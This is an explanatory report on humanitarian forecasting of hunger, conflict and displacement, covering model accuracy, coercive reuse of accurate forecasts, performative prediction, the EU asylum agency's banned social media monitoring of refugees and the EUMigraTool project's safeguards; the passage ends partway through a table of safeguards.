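# Accurate forecasts of famine, conflict and displacement: who acts on them, and which safeguards hold

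## How humanitarian forecasts work, and why accuracy does not make them safe

A humanitarian forecast is an estimate of future hunger, violence or displacement that aid agencies use to decide where to send help and whom to protect. UN bodies, charities, universities and governments all produce them. A forecast is called an early warning if it reaches people soon enough for them to act before the harm occurs. The people a forecast describes usually live under an authority (a government, state agency or armed group with power over them) that can often read the forecast too. If 10,000 refugees are expected at a border crossing, an aid agency can use the forecast to send tents and doctors there, but a government can use it to send soldiers to close the crossing. The first is protective use and the second is coercive use, which covers any action to stop, control, deprive or attack the people the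 forecast describes.

### What agencies forecast, and what they do with the result

Hunger forecasts use data on rainfall, harvests, market prices and illness, and typically look some months ahead, to the next harvest or lean season. In Somalia, a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization tracks food prices market by market and runs a dashboard of rainfall, river levels, vegetation and disease. Forecasts of violence estimate the risk of new or worsening fighting, or the number of deaths. In 2022, researchers at Uppsala University published forecasts of conflict deaths for the following three years. Displacement forecasts estimate how many people will flee within their country or across a border. Hunger and violence both cause people to flee, so displacement models usually use data on both.

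How far ahead a forecast should look depends on the decision it informs. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) recommend a two-month forecast for an office that must order supplies six weeks in advance. Annual budgets need forecasts of a year or more.

Anticipatory action is aid that an agency releases before a crisis because a forecast has crossed an agreed threshold. It developed around weather hazards, for which reliable forecasts already existed. *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) cites a count of about 70 such schemes in 35 countries in 2022. Agencies activated 47 of them and reached 3.6 million people. Anticipatory action for conflict is much less developed. In the 2023 count, only one of 47 active schemes dealt with population movement. Kjærum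 and Madsen, who work for the Danish Refugee Council, a humanitarian organisation, attribute this partly to the difficulty of the settings and partly to the lack of accurate forecasts.

Their organisation has tried to fill the gap. In Akobo, a South Sudanese town where cattle raids and revenge killings drive people from their homes, it set up a staged plan with local peace committees. After a forecast of 1,000 more displaced people, staff assess needs and list vulnerable households, which is cheap and useful even if nobody flees. If people then start moving in from the outskirts, the committees open talks between the communities. Staff stockpile relief goods and warn residents only when raids and abductions follow and young men disappear from the markets to mobilise. *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement* (Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo, 2025) reports that in Dédougou, Burkina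 Faso, the council forecast a large influx in 2024 and worked with local alert committees to identify housing and store household goods before it came.

### A displacement model, step by step

*An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025), published in May 2025 by a researcher at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), describes a model that estimates the risk, for each of 219 countries, that large numbers of people will leave as refugees or asylum seekers. The model uses a threshold instead of predicting exact numbers, which are uncertain even after the fact. The threshold is set at 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000 people a year and converted to a monthly rate, from about 170 people at the low end to 2,100 at the top. Each month in each country falls into one of three classes: the outflow has jumped and is above the threshold (roughly 3 percent of observations), it is above the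 threshold without a jump (33 percent), or it is below the threshold (64 percent).

The model uses 95 input variables, including past battles and deaths, economic output, disasters, measures of political stability drawn from news reports, and the prices of staples such as maize and rice, since food insecurity often comes before people flee. A standard statistical technique compresses the 95 into five composite variables that keep about 90 percent of the variation. Slow-moving inputs enter with a delay, so a forecast made in December for March uses economic data from December. For violence, the model instead uses another group's forecast of conflict in March. Henningsen found that this worked better than using past conflict data alone, but any error in the conflict forecast carries over into the displacement forecast.

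Three machine-learning models, each trained to distinguish between two of the classes, turn these inputs into probabilities. A final step combines the probabilities into three numbers that sum to one. The output is a monthly risk index for each country, forecast one, three and six months ahead.

Henningsen measured accuracy mainly on forecasts for March to June 2024. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where zero is perfect. At the 2,000 threshold, the score rose from 0.12 for forecasts one month ahead to 0.16 for those six months ahead. At 25,000, it stayed at 0.08 or 0.09 over the same range. Henningsen concludes that large crises leave stronger signals. She may well be right, but part of the improvement is arithmetic, because rarer events produce lower Brier scores even when a forecaster only quotes their usual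 frequency. The model also tends to overstate the risk of a sudden jump when it puts that risk between 30 and 50 percent, and it is less reliable for movements below 5,000 people. Henningsen recommends it as an aid to judgment and advises against using it to trigger aid automatically.

The index covers whole countries of origin. It gives no route, district or destination, so a border guard or camp manager could do little with it.

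The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, developed with IBM, works at the same national scale but looks one to three years ahead and forecasts the total number of displaced people. The version used for the council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) covers 26 countries and uses 148 indicators. Kjærum and Madsen report that in a test on 214 past forecasts, Foresight missed the official figure by an average of 19 percent and a median of 11 percent. In 123 cases where aid agencies had published planning figures, Foresight's average error was 19 percent, a modest improvement on the agencies' 23 percent.

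Foresight has been less accurate in recent years. In March 2025 the council forecast 4.2 million more displaced people that year, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mln in 2025-2026*. But the worldwide total fell from about 123 million to 117.8 million (Egeland, 2026, *117.8 million people displaced*). The comparison is rough, since Foresight covers only some countries. The *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026), from the Geneva monitoring centre IDMC, attributes the drop in internal displacement largely to returns in parts of Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria. Foresight's 2026 forecast used data that stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out people fleeing the war in the Middle East, according to Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027*.

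Agencies need finer detail to act on a forecast, so the council built a second model, AHEAD, which forecasts displacement in each province three to four months ahead. In tests on Burkina Faso's 45 provinces, its average error was 15 percent, against 21 percent for assuming no change. Where displacement had risen by more than about a third, the error grew to 34 percent. If the council had acted whenever the model forecast 1,200 more displaced people, it would have made the right decision 69 percent of the time, missed a crisis 17 percent of the time and raised a false alarm 14 percent of the time. Raising the trigger to 10,000 increases the share of right decisions to 90 percent, but the forecast would then trigger action only 12 percent of the time, so most of the right decisions would be decisions not to act.

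Sophisticated methods do not always forecast better than simple ones. For Somalia's 18 regions, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz found that a plain average of all past arrivals beat every machine-learning model they tried at three months and came close to the best of them at one month. But an average can never warn of a sudden change in arrivals, which is the purpose of early warning.

### Three ways a forecast can do harm

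The most familiar harm from forecasts comes from errors, which better forecasting reduces. In early August 2017, UNHCR's monitoring tool rated Bangladesh at medium risk of an emergency. Three weeks later, Rohingya refugees began crossing from Myanmar in huge numbers, and the agency had little emergency stock and only a small team there. False alarms also tie up supplies that people need elsewhere, and residents who hear one may sell their belongings and leave unnecessarily.

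Accuracy does not prevent the coercive use of a forecast. Kjærum and Madsen warn that if one side in a conflict gets hold of a displacement forecast, it may strike the other side first. They also see a difficult choice about whether to share forecasts with local officials. Sharing can ease the suspicion that aid workers are encouraging people to flee, but in some places those officials are themselves a party to the fighting. The danger comes from the forecast being right, since an attacker gains nothing by waiting on the wrong road.

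The broadest evidence on how forecasters themselves see this comes from Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, who interviewed 21 practitioners and academics for 40 to 65 minutes each. They asked what harm a published forecast can do and who should prevent it. One researcher sorted the transcripts by hand while, separately, the team had a language model, Claude 2.1, do the same; the team then checked the model's quotations and merged the results. Four categories came out, borrowed from a Microsoft framework for technology in general:

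- risk of injury, physical or emotional
- denial of important services, including misdirected aid and financial loss
- infringement of human rights, including privacy and freedom of movement
- erosion of social and democratic structures, for instance through manipulation

Most of the examples concern inaccurate forecasts, such as those that left stock unsold or missed a hurricane's turn. Misuse came up less often. A computer science professor who maps displacement to help aid agencies could imagine warring parties using the same maps. The professor also wondered, while admitting it was a guess, whether the EU asylum agency's migration forecasts served to keep people from coming. A software executive said "The better the forecast, the worse the harm" of a criminal organisation that uses forecasts to plan its crimes.

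Rostami-Tabar and colleagues classify the harms of forecasting in a grid of accuracy against intent. Under "intended harm from accurate forecasts" they place a hostile force that uses a forecast to attack where displaced families will gather. That label is slightly misleading because the forecaster meant no harm. "Repurposing" is more precise, since someone uses the forecast for an end its makers did not have in mind. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues judge that most of the risk comes from the difficulty of forecasting and less of it from malice. Their interviews cannot establish whether this is true in war zones, because only one of the 21 interviewees worked in the humanitarian sector, while many came from retail, software and supply chains. On hostile reuse of forecasts, the interviewees mostly described possibilities and gave few documented cases.

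They also observe that forecasts usually describe totals, so they contain little personal data and attract less legal scrutiny. But an army could use a forecast that places 5,000 displaced people in a valley to shell them without knowing any of their names. This is group harm, which affects people as members of a described group even though nobody has identified them individually.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

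The third source of harm is the forecast's own effect on events. Economists have worried about this since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely published economic forecast would alter the activity it described. Machine-learning researchers now call this performative prediction. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it, predicting an event can change it, which makes the forecast either wrong or self-fulfilling.

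In 2023, a forecast showed a heightened risk of displacement in Akobo, and the Danish Refugee Council arranged talks between the communities. Easton-Calabria and two colleagues credit the talks with preventing violence and significantly reducing displacement, but they give no figures, and one of them works for the council. If they are right, the forecast helped reduce the displacement it warned of, and anyone who scored it only on the outcome would count it as a false alarm.

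A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. A technology lead in government, interviewed by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, said that officials who see a forecast of unrest may crack down quickly to stop it, and that the crackdown may then cause or worsen the unrest. Coercive use and performativity coincide in this case, but they don't always. If a government closes a border against refugees who then arrive in exactly the numbers forecast, the forecast has changed how they are treated but not how many arrive.

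A public forecast can come true even if people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an argument for this from the 1950s. Let *f* be the forecast share of a town's people who will flee, between 0 and 1, and let *R(f)* be the share who flee once *f* is public. The forecast comes true if *f = R(f)*. Suppose *R* is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause no sudden jumps in the outcome. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at *f* = 0 or above it at *f* = 1, so the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

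Several different forecasts may each prove accurate if published. Suppose a militia is camped near a town. If an agency publishes a forecast that 10 percent of residents will flee, the militia stays in its camp and 10 percent flee. If the forecast is 90 percent, the militia takes it as a sign that the town's defences are collapsing, attacks, and 90 percent flee. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so the agency cannot use accuracy to choose which to publish.

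In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always find, with a manageable amount of data and computation, forecasts that stay calibrated even though they shape events. Calibrated means that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. He also constructed a case in which a forecast passes every such calibration test while explaining none of the variation in what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a forecaster can achieve a low error either by learning the world as it is or by steering the world towards the forecast. An authority that forecasts few arrivals and also controls the road could make its forecast come true by closing the road.

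### An invented example

A small calculation brings out how accuracy and coercion interact. All its numbers are invented. An agency forecasts that a large group will reach a remote border district next month. If the forecast is correct, the agency has food and shelter waiting and helps *B* = 1,500 people who would otherwise have gone without. The district's authority may respond to the same correct forecast by closing the road, which strands *H* = 5,000 people. It might have closed the road anyway; publication raises the chance by *q*. Let *p* be the hit rate, the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose that false alarms cost nothing. The average net effect of publishing, in people, is then

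*p(B − qH)*

| Added chance of closure, *q* | Hit rate *p* = 0.5 | Hit rate *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +250 | +450 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −250 | −450 |

The bracket is 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 when *q* is 0.2, and 1,500 − 2,000 = −500 when *q* is 0.4. A more accurate forecast therefore increases the benefit in the first case and the damage in the second. The sign depends only on whether *q* is below or above *B/H*, which is 0.3 here.

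Some of the assumptions favor accuracy and others do not. The formula counts one person stranded as equal to one person helped. If being stranded is twice as bad, the turning point drops to 0.15. False alarms do cause harm in practice, and a more accurate forecast produces fewer of them. If each false alarm leaves 500 people worse off and *q* is 0.35, raising the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the average loss from 375 people to 275, so accuracy helps even though publishing still does more harm than good.

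*q* may grow with *p*, because authorities pay more attention to forecasters with a good record. If *q* is always half of *p*, a forecast with a hit rate of 0.5 has a small benefit, +125 people, but at 0.9 the result is −675. Under this assumption, the improvement in accuracy makes publication harmful.

An agency that wants to keep publishing therefore has to lower *q* without losing too much of *B*. It can publish only totals for larger areas or longer periods (aggregation), limit who sees the forecast or can run the model (access control), or forbid uses incompatible with the original purpose (purpose limitation).

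The formula also leaves out what people do for themselves, such as reading the forecast and leaving early by another road. Its largest omission is how *q* depends on the authority's own intelligence. An armed group with no aircraft and few informants might learn a great deal from a published map, so *q* could be high. A government whose drones and border guards already watch the road may learn nothing new, and the same may be true of any authority that can ask an AI system for a forecast. If so, *q* is close to zero, and an agency that withholds its forecast deprives 1,500 people of help without keeping the road open for anyone.

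## Refugee social media monitoring that passed from the UN to an EU agency

UNHCR began monitoring refugees' social media in 2016 as research for a campaign to inform refugees. The EU asylum agency, then called the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), took over the project in 2017 and sent the results to border guards and police. The EU's data protection authority banned the monitoring in 2019. One of Rostami-Tabar and colleagues' interviewees suspected that the same agency's forecasts served to keep people out.

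The project produced a kind of early warning without AI forecasts. A few people read social media posts and described changes in the routes smugglers advertised, the prices they charged and the worries refugees expressed. They gave no probabilities, so nobody could score their reports for accuracy as the Danish Refugee Council scores Foresight. The case is still worth studying because both the organisation that started the work and the regulator that stopped it recorded their reasons.

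### What the UNHCR team read

When large numbers of people reached Europe in 2015, UNHCR saw that most had set out knowing little about the journey or asylum law, and that smugglers exploited this. It planned a campaign to counter the smugglers' claims, so that people who could choose whether to leave could make an informed decision. First it needed to know what these people were telling each other. UNHCR's *From a Refugee Perspective*, published in April 2017, describes the team that began this work in March 2016: a project manager, two Arabic speakers, one speaker of Pashto and Dari (the main languages of Afghanistan) and a copy editor.

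Focus groups told UNHCR that Twitter and Instagram mattered little to Arabic speakers and Afghans, so the researchers began with a few Facebook pages and worked outwards until they were following a couple of hundred. They used accounts created for the purpose and only watched, except when they asked Facebook to close smuggling pages that misused UNHCR's logo. They could not see private channels such as WhatsApp and Viber, where smugglers negotiated with clients.

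Their weekly reports described the smuggling market in detail. In July 2016, a smuggled flight from Turkey to Britain cost about €11,000. Two months later it cost €18,000, a rise the team linked to news that the migrant camp at Calais would close. The price of the land route from Turkey to Austria fell by almost half in September, perhaps because a new route had opened through Bulgaria. The same information could lead an aid agency to prepare shelter in Bulgaria or a border force to send patrols.

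The team also followed people's mood. In March, Syrians and Iraqis were comparing wave heights and life jackets for the crossing to Greece. By September, a growing number were discussing how to go home. In August, many Afghans wrote that the EU's migration deal with Turkey might collapse and the borders might reopen.

The researchers learned little from Facebook about why people had left, because users discussed how to get to Europe and had no need to explain their reasons to each other. UNHCR learned the reasons from surveys of new arrivals in Greece. In small samples in May 2016, more than 71 percent of Afghans and more than 92 percent of Syrians cited war or conflict. The social media findings contained a lot about routes, prices and forged papers and much less about the dangers that entitle people to asylum, so they were better suited to controlling movement than to judging who needed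 protection.

### Why UNHCR gave the project away

UNHCR had meant the monitoring to be temporary, but the reports proved popular. Before the EU took over, they were already going to several hundred recipients: governments, EU bodies, UNHCR's own field workers, other parts of the UN and "even law enforcement agencies". Some recipients asked for a deeper look at particular sites, which was more than three researchers could manage. UNHCR also decided that it had neither the resources nor the mandate to follow up many of the findings. EASO, which helped EU countries run their asylum systems, would make the monitoring a permanent service. It began taking over on 1 January 2017, and UNHCR expected to complete the transfer that April.

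UNHCR noticed that demand for the reports had outgrown their humanitarian purpose, and it passed them to an organisation that could meet the demand, without any leak or theft. It could instead have stopped the reports when the campaign research was done, or taken the police off the mailing list.

The benefits of this sharing were also uncertain. Vincent Cochetel, who directed UNHCR's Europe bureau, wrote in the foreword that the reports had improved understanding of migration but that there was "no evidence" they had led to better preparedness or contingency planning in Europe. The same trafficking networks posted their offers week after week, which made him doubt that some governments wanted to stop them. He was describing only 2016, and missing evidence does not prove that the reports had no benefit. But nobody had shown that the benefit (*B* in the invented example above) was above zero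 when the project expanded, and in that example a forecast with no benefit does net harm if it adds any chance of a road closure.

### How the purpose and the readership changed

EASO's version was much larger than the UN's. The table combines UNHCR's report, EASO's (2019) data protection record and the list of recipients EASO gave the regulator.

| | UNHCR, 2016 | EASO, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research for an information campaign | Reports on routes, smuggling offers and discussion of asylum, for officials |
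| Platforms | Mainly Facebook | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Twitter |
| Languages | Arabic, Dari, Pashto | Twelve, including Tigrinya, Hausa, Edo and Russian |
| Recipients | Several hundred, not listed by name | Authorities in 28 countries, ten EU bodies, four international organisations |

The national recipients of the reports were mainly ministries and asylum agencies. The EU recipients included Frontex (the border guard agency), Europol (the police agency) and the Fundamental Rights Agency. Interpol and UNHCR also received the reports. In its record, EASO describes the people it monitored as "targeted audiences" and lists potential asylum seekers and the diaspora alongside smugglers and human traffickers.

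EASO's management board, through which EU countries and the European Commission oversaw the agency, praised its "achievements in social media monitoring" in the activity report for 2018.

### The regulator's decision

EASO had no data protection officer until late 2018 and did not formally assess the risks in the project's first two years. In December 2018 it asked for advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law on EU institutions. The assistant supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2019), replied in *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* and imposed a temporary ban.

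The ban most likely dates from 30 September 2019, the date on EASO's own record of the project. EASO had no obvious reason to backdate an order against itself. The published letter is undated. News coverage could suggest mid-November, because the EDPS web page that carries the letter, *Social media monitoring reports* (2019), is dated 14 November and has a file name that points to 12 November. The November dates probably belong to the version prepared for publication, with names removed.

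Wiewiórowski banned the monitoring because it had no legal basis. Under the 2010 law that created it, EASO could analyse data on a "sudden arrival of large numbers" of people from outside the EU. He found that long-term monitoring did not meet that condition. The law also referred to exchanging information with member states and the Commission, which is different from searching Facebook. Collecting information on smuggling and trafficking fell outside EASO's mandate. The project had also exceeded UNHCR's mandate, which was partly why UNHCR gave it away.

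He then set out what EASO would have to fix if it ever obtained a legal basis, including purpose limitation. The sample reports stated that EASO had collected the information "for the sole purpose of analyzing the discourse among these communities", which closely resembles UNHCR's description of its original research. By 2019 that statement was out of date, because governments and the Commission were using the reports to manage immigration, a purpose it did not mention. He said that sending the reports to Interpol raised "additional and serious questions".

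Wiewiórowski's point about fairness bears most directly on coercive use. People posted about routes and borders to help others move, and EASO's reports helped authorities control that movement. Users had not expected this, and it was likely to defeat their purpose. Someone who warns friends about a new checkpoint may also alert the police that people are looking for a way round it. He feared that people who knew of the monitoring would become afraid to speak or organise, and thought the right of asylum might also be at risk.

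EASO had repeatedly told its regulator that the reports contained no personal data. In June 2019 it gave him report 67-19 as a sample, and page 13 contained email addresses and a phone number. He did not specify whose they were. The mistake was small and easy to correct, but it showed that the agency's checks had failed even on a report it had picked for him to see.

### Harm to a group without names

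Wiewiórowski also objected to what he called group discrimination, which removing the phone number would not have prevented. Drawing on a book about group privacy, he argued that analysts can compare many people's posts and predict how the group will behave, including where it is likely to move. The prediction can put the whole group at risk, even if each member controls their own data.

Suppose analysts learn from posts in Edo, a language of southern Nigeria, that people have begun to leave from a new stretch of coast. They remove every name and report only the change of route. Police then stop Nigerians on that coast, including some who have never used Facebook. The report has harmed these people, but they have no posts to delete or data to correct.

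Wiewiórowski was partly concerned about errors. EASO found its subjects by language and keyword, which can lead to false assumptions about how a group behaves, and social media posts are often untrue. One sample gave a suspiciously exact count of 195 Nigerians who had returned home voluntarily from Libya. But the argument also holds when the information is accurate, because in the example of the coast, better information makes it easier for the police to find people.

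His recommendations on group discrimination were much weaker than his description of the problem. He told EASO to keep revising its list of languages and keywords and "encouraged" it to introduce further safeguards. The ban applied because analysts had to read identifiable people's posts, which counts as processing personal data even if no name reaches the final report. It did not depend on the risk of group discrimination. A regulator would therefore have much weaker grounds to act against a displacement forecast built from rainfall, food prices and national conflict totals.

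EASO's paperwork has the same gap. Its record describes reports for Interpol and other outside bodies, but lists only "N/A" under "recipients of the data". That entry is consistent with the agency's reasoning that if the reports contained no personal data, nobody received any. Someone reading only that entry would not learn that police were receiving information about thousands of refugees.

### EASO's defence and the case for watching smugglers

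According to Wiewiórowski, EASO defended the monitoring by saying that the posts were public and that it kept very little data. Its analysts translated posts in their heads as they read, irreversibly blurred documents in images and deleted their browser history every week. They mostly searched for combinations of slang terms, which reduced the number of people whose posts the searches returned. The agency also reported keen interest from member states.

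Some of this was reasonable, but EASO's written risk assessment was poor. It argued that users could expect EU institutions to read their posts because European leaders had spoken about fighting abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski doubted that many of these users, most of them apparently from outside the EU, had heard such statements. EASO itself, in the same document, rated the likelihood that users were unaware of the monitoring at 3, apparently out of 4. It had also told him that it deleted what it read, but it kept the finished reports for five years by default, and staff had further copies on their devices.

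EASO also said its reports had helped detect migrants on their way to Europe, according to a news report quoted in Statewatch's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, but it gave no figures there. If the claim is true, it supports the regulator's view that the reports helped control movement.

A better argument for monitoring is that smugglers' clients often needed protection from them. UNHCR's researchers found evidence of smugglers forcing people onto overcrowded boats at gunpoint, and late in 2016 they saw a video of men beating two bound Afghans, apparently to extort money. *The Use of Social Media in the Fight Against Migrant Smuggling*, from EMN Belgium, the Belgian office of an EU migration network, concludes that social media had made smuggling larger, more effective and harder to investigate. EU governments called for monitoring of internet content in March 2016, the month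 UNHCR's project began, but they struggled to do it themselves. *Dangerous digital liaisons*, from COMPAS, a migration research centre at Oxford, reports that member states blamed a lack of resources, EU privacy law and the shortage of court rulings on electronic evidence.

This justifies watching smugglers, but how far it justifies reading refugees' conversations depends on whether investigators could have watched one without the other. UNHCR's findings suggest that this differed by language. Smugglers who served Afghans ran hundreds of their own pages, with prices and phone numbers, so investigators could have followed those without monitoring other Afghans. Arabic-speaking smugglers had no more than about 50 pages and groups. They mostly advertised in the roughly 500 that refugees had created for themselves, where it would have been hard to watch smugglers without also watching refugees.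 EASO's project covered both smugglers and refugees, along with general talk about life in Europe. One sample report described Arabic speakers' discussions of "a European version of Islam", which has no evident connection to smuggling.

The Commission has since tried a narrower approach. Eunews reported in 2026 that several migrants had seen posts on TikTok and elsewhere claiming that the border between Morocco and Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, had suddenly opened. The Commission suspected that criminal networks had spread or exploited the rumour, and it arranged for fact-checkers who know the area to report harmful falsehoods to Meta and TikTok. Correcting a false rumour can save people from a dangerous and pointless journey, and it doesn't require weekly reports on their mood. It can also become a way to control migration, since the Commission's example of what to report was content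 about a possible new mass crossing.

### What the law permits now

Wiewiórowski did not want to rule out such monitoring permanently. He suggested that lawmakers authorise it openly by adding to the draft law for EASO's successor both a reference to publicly available sources and safeguards for the people monitored.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2303* (2021) replaced EASO with the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) and broadened its task. The agency must now gather information on refugee flows and possible large arrivals at all times, which removes the old objection that it could act only on a sudden arrival. It may also process personal data for this analysis. But the article on sources lists only member states, EU bodies, UNHCR and "relevant organisations" with expertise. It mentions neither social media nor public sources in general. The next article does allow data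 from "publicly accessible" sources in the agency's legal databases, so the drafters could have used the same wording for this analysis.

The 2021 law does not seem to permit a return of the old project. EUAA could argue that the list of sources is open because it begins with the words "in particular", but Wiewiórowski had already considered this wording in the draft and concluded that it covered only organisations comparable to those listed. The agency may use "all relevant sources of information" when it writes about conditions in refugees' countries of origin. But those reports exist mainly to help officials judge asylum claims, so they would be a weak justification for tracking routes.

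The 2021 regulation also restricts who may receive personal data. The agency may not pass it to international organisations, which would include Interpol, except for limited details in resettlement cases with the refugee's consent. It may send personal data to Frontex and Europol when they need it for their own tasks. These restrictions do not cover reports that contain no personal data.

### What the agency and others have done since

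EUAA now relies mainly on official figures. Its early warning and preparedness system, which EASO already ran, collects indicators from national authorities on the main stages of the asylum process. The *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Asylum* (2026) uses this system to count about 822,000 asylum applications in 2025, 19 percent fewer than the year before. The agency also supplied data for the Commission's first annual asylum and migration report, issued in November 2025 alongside a decision on which countries were under migratory pressure. These figures cover people who have already applied for asylum, so they provide far less information about people who are still travelling.

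There is no clear public evidence that EUAA has resumed the weekly social media reports, but it is still interested in public sources. A data protection record from EUAA (2024) describes a platform of national officials who serve as experts on open-source intelligence in asylum, which is research using public material and can include social media. The record concerns the officials' contact details and does not show that the agency monitors anyone. If the officials do such research in their own countries, they answer to their national data protection authorities, not the EDPS.

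Plans for similar monitoring have already moved from an EU agency to a national one. *Beyond the Border* (Chelioudakis, 2026) describes how Frontex offered up to €400,000 in September 2019 for a contractor to monitor migrants, smugglers, diaspora communities and civil society groups online and to predict irregular migration. Frontex cancelled the tender that November, after journalists and privacy groups questioned whether it was legal. In February 2022 a researcher found that the Greek coast guard was seeking software to do much the same, as part of a €726,000 project partly funded by the EU. Unlike EASO's analysts, the Greek system was to use AI. It would use automated accounts that imitated human users to map people's contacts, and would store conversations from Telegram groups of up to 10,000 people.

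Chelioudakis is not neutral, since he runs Homo Digitalis, one of the groups that complained to the Greek data protection authority, but his dates come from official procurement records. The authority opened an investigation in February 2022, the coast guard awarded the contract that September, and the companies delivered the software in March 2023. In July 2026 he wrote that it was still unclear from the investigation whether the coast guard had ever used the software.

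## EUMigraTool: a migration forecasting tool built with safeguards

EUMigraTool forecasts asylum applications for European aid organisations. Its developers took more care than EASO, which monitored refugees' posts for almost two years before it asked its regulator for advice. They assessed the risks about six months into the project, appointed outside ethics advisers and excluded national governments from the tool's users. Campaigners still demanded that the developers withdraw the tool, and by 2024 they had put it on hold.

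### What the developers set out to build

EUMigraTool came out of ITFLOWS, a three-year research project that began in September 2020 with about €5 million from the EU. Its 14 partners included universities, a technology company and the Italian Red Cross. Cristina Blasi Casagran, a legal scholar at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, coordinated the project, and engineers at the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece built much of the software. Charities struggle to plan because their information about arrivals is fragmented, Blasi Casagran explains in *Predictive tool to help NGOs better manage migrant needs*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

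*Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) gives an example of how charities in Italy could use a forecast. If they learn that 100 to 150 asylum seekers will arrive from Mali next month and that 60 percent will be women, they can prepare enough beds, sanitary products and food for pregnant women.

The developers narrowed the list of intended users over time. Stavropoulos, Gkevrekis and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary release of the EMT*, aimed to provide evidence to "practitioners and policymakers" and set up separate accounts for charities and municipalities. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, still included municipalities among the intended users in 2023. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos restrict the forecasts to humanitarian and civil society organisations. Municipalities are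 also authorities, and a town council that expects more Syrians could open a shelter or press the government to send them elsewhere.

### How the forecasts work

The main forecast is the number of people from one country who will apply for asylum in one EU country next month. The 2022 version covered eight countries of origin, including Syria, Nigeria and Afghanistan, and eight destinations, including Germany, Greece and Italy. For most pairs of countries, the method had four steps:

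1. Software downloads about 250 headlines a day from GDELT, a free database of world news. It takes only articles that name the country of origin at least three or four times.
2. It translates the headlines into English and removes the names of countries.
3. A statistical model sorts the headlines into 30 topics. It learned these topics from 2.7 million articles in American publications, which the developers admit skewed them slightly.
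4. A neural network combines each month's mix of topics with past asylum applications and estimates the number for the next month.

The headlines are useful because Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes asylum figures two or three months late. Some charities could do little with one month's notice, so the developers later added forecasts for three to five months ahead, based mostly on Google searches.

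A separate simulation, Flee, follows imaginary people as they leave conflict zones for camps in neighbouring countries. *Human Rights Risks of Migration Flow Predictions and Policy Implications*, by Tschalaer, Xanthaki and Xanthopoulou of the project's human rights team, says Flee can also estimate the effect of closing a border. An aid agency could use that estimate to decide where people will need a camp, but a government could also use it to decide whether to close the border.

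### Accuracy and resolution

The forecasts worked best where many people applied. Stavropoulos and colleagues found that the main method explained 50 to 80 percent of the variation in applications on most busy routes, such as Afghanistan to Italy. On routes with few applications, such as Mali to Greece, it explained only 10 to 50 percent, while projecting past figures forward explained 40 to 70 percent. The team therefore picked the best method for each pair of countries, but warned that this carried a high risk of overfitting, or matching quirks of past data that will not recur.

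Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos later tested the model on monthly figures from March 2018 to June 2022. They measured each forecast's error as a share of the true figure and took the median. They report "up to 80% accuracy", which presumably means a median error of 20 percent at best, with half the forecasts missing by more than that. The Danish Refugee Council compared AHEAD with a simple assumption that the future will be like the present. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos don't compare their model with the assumption that next month will be like this month, so it is hard to tell how much the headlines improve the forecasts.

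Asylum applications are also an imperfect measure of arrivals. *Migration Predictions with a Pinch of Salt* (2025), which Xanthaki co-wrote, points out that Eurostat's figures leave out people who want asylum but have not managed to apply. A charity that prepared for the forecast number could run short of beds. The project eventually noticed the mismatch and changed its approach, but the paper warns that others could easily overlook it.

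Like Henningsen's risk index, the forecasts covered whole countries and months, though they gave some breakdown by age and gender. They would therefore have been little use for planning a patrol, but a government could cite a forecast of more Nigerian applicants as a reason to tighten visa rules for Nigerians.

Charities that tested the tool asked for more detail: the number of children travelling alone, the make-up of families, people's education and skills, and conditions in the countries they passed through. A shelter could use all of this, but some of it, especially the information on transit countries, could also interest a border force.

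### The module on tension

Another part of EUMigraTool dealt with tension between migrants and residents. Its developers collected Twitter posts about migration and classified them as hateful, negative, neutral or positive. Users could see the results for each European country and year since 2013. A second chart showed national conditions that researchers had linked to attitudes to immigration, such as unemployment and education.

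The developers described this as identifying "potential tensions", but the 2022 version mostly displayed past opinion and gave no probability of future trouble. Unlike EASO's monitoring, it looked at attitudes towards migrants rather than migrants' plans. The project's ethics board worried that automated accounts would distort the results, and asked how the team would comply with data protection law when using tweets.

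If a government used this module coercively, it would do so mainly after people arrived. A government that learned where hostility is high might spend more on language classes and local mediation there. It might also use the finding to justify refusing asylum seekers or housing them away from everyone else.

### The safeguards and what each was meant to stop

*Report on human rights, ethical, societal and data protection risks assessments* (Guillén, Teodoro and colleagues, 2021) sets out the project's legal and ethical risks and proposes ways to reduce them. The table lists the main safeguards from the developers' documents and the problem each one addressed.

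| Safeguard | What the developers did | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian purpose | Limited the forecasts to charities and, at first, municipalities | Border control by governments |
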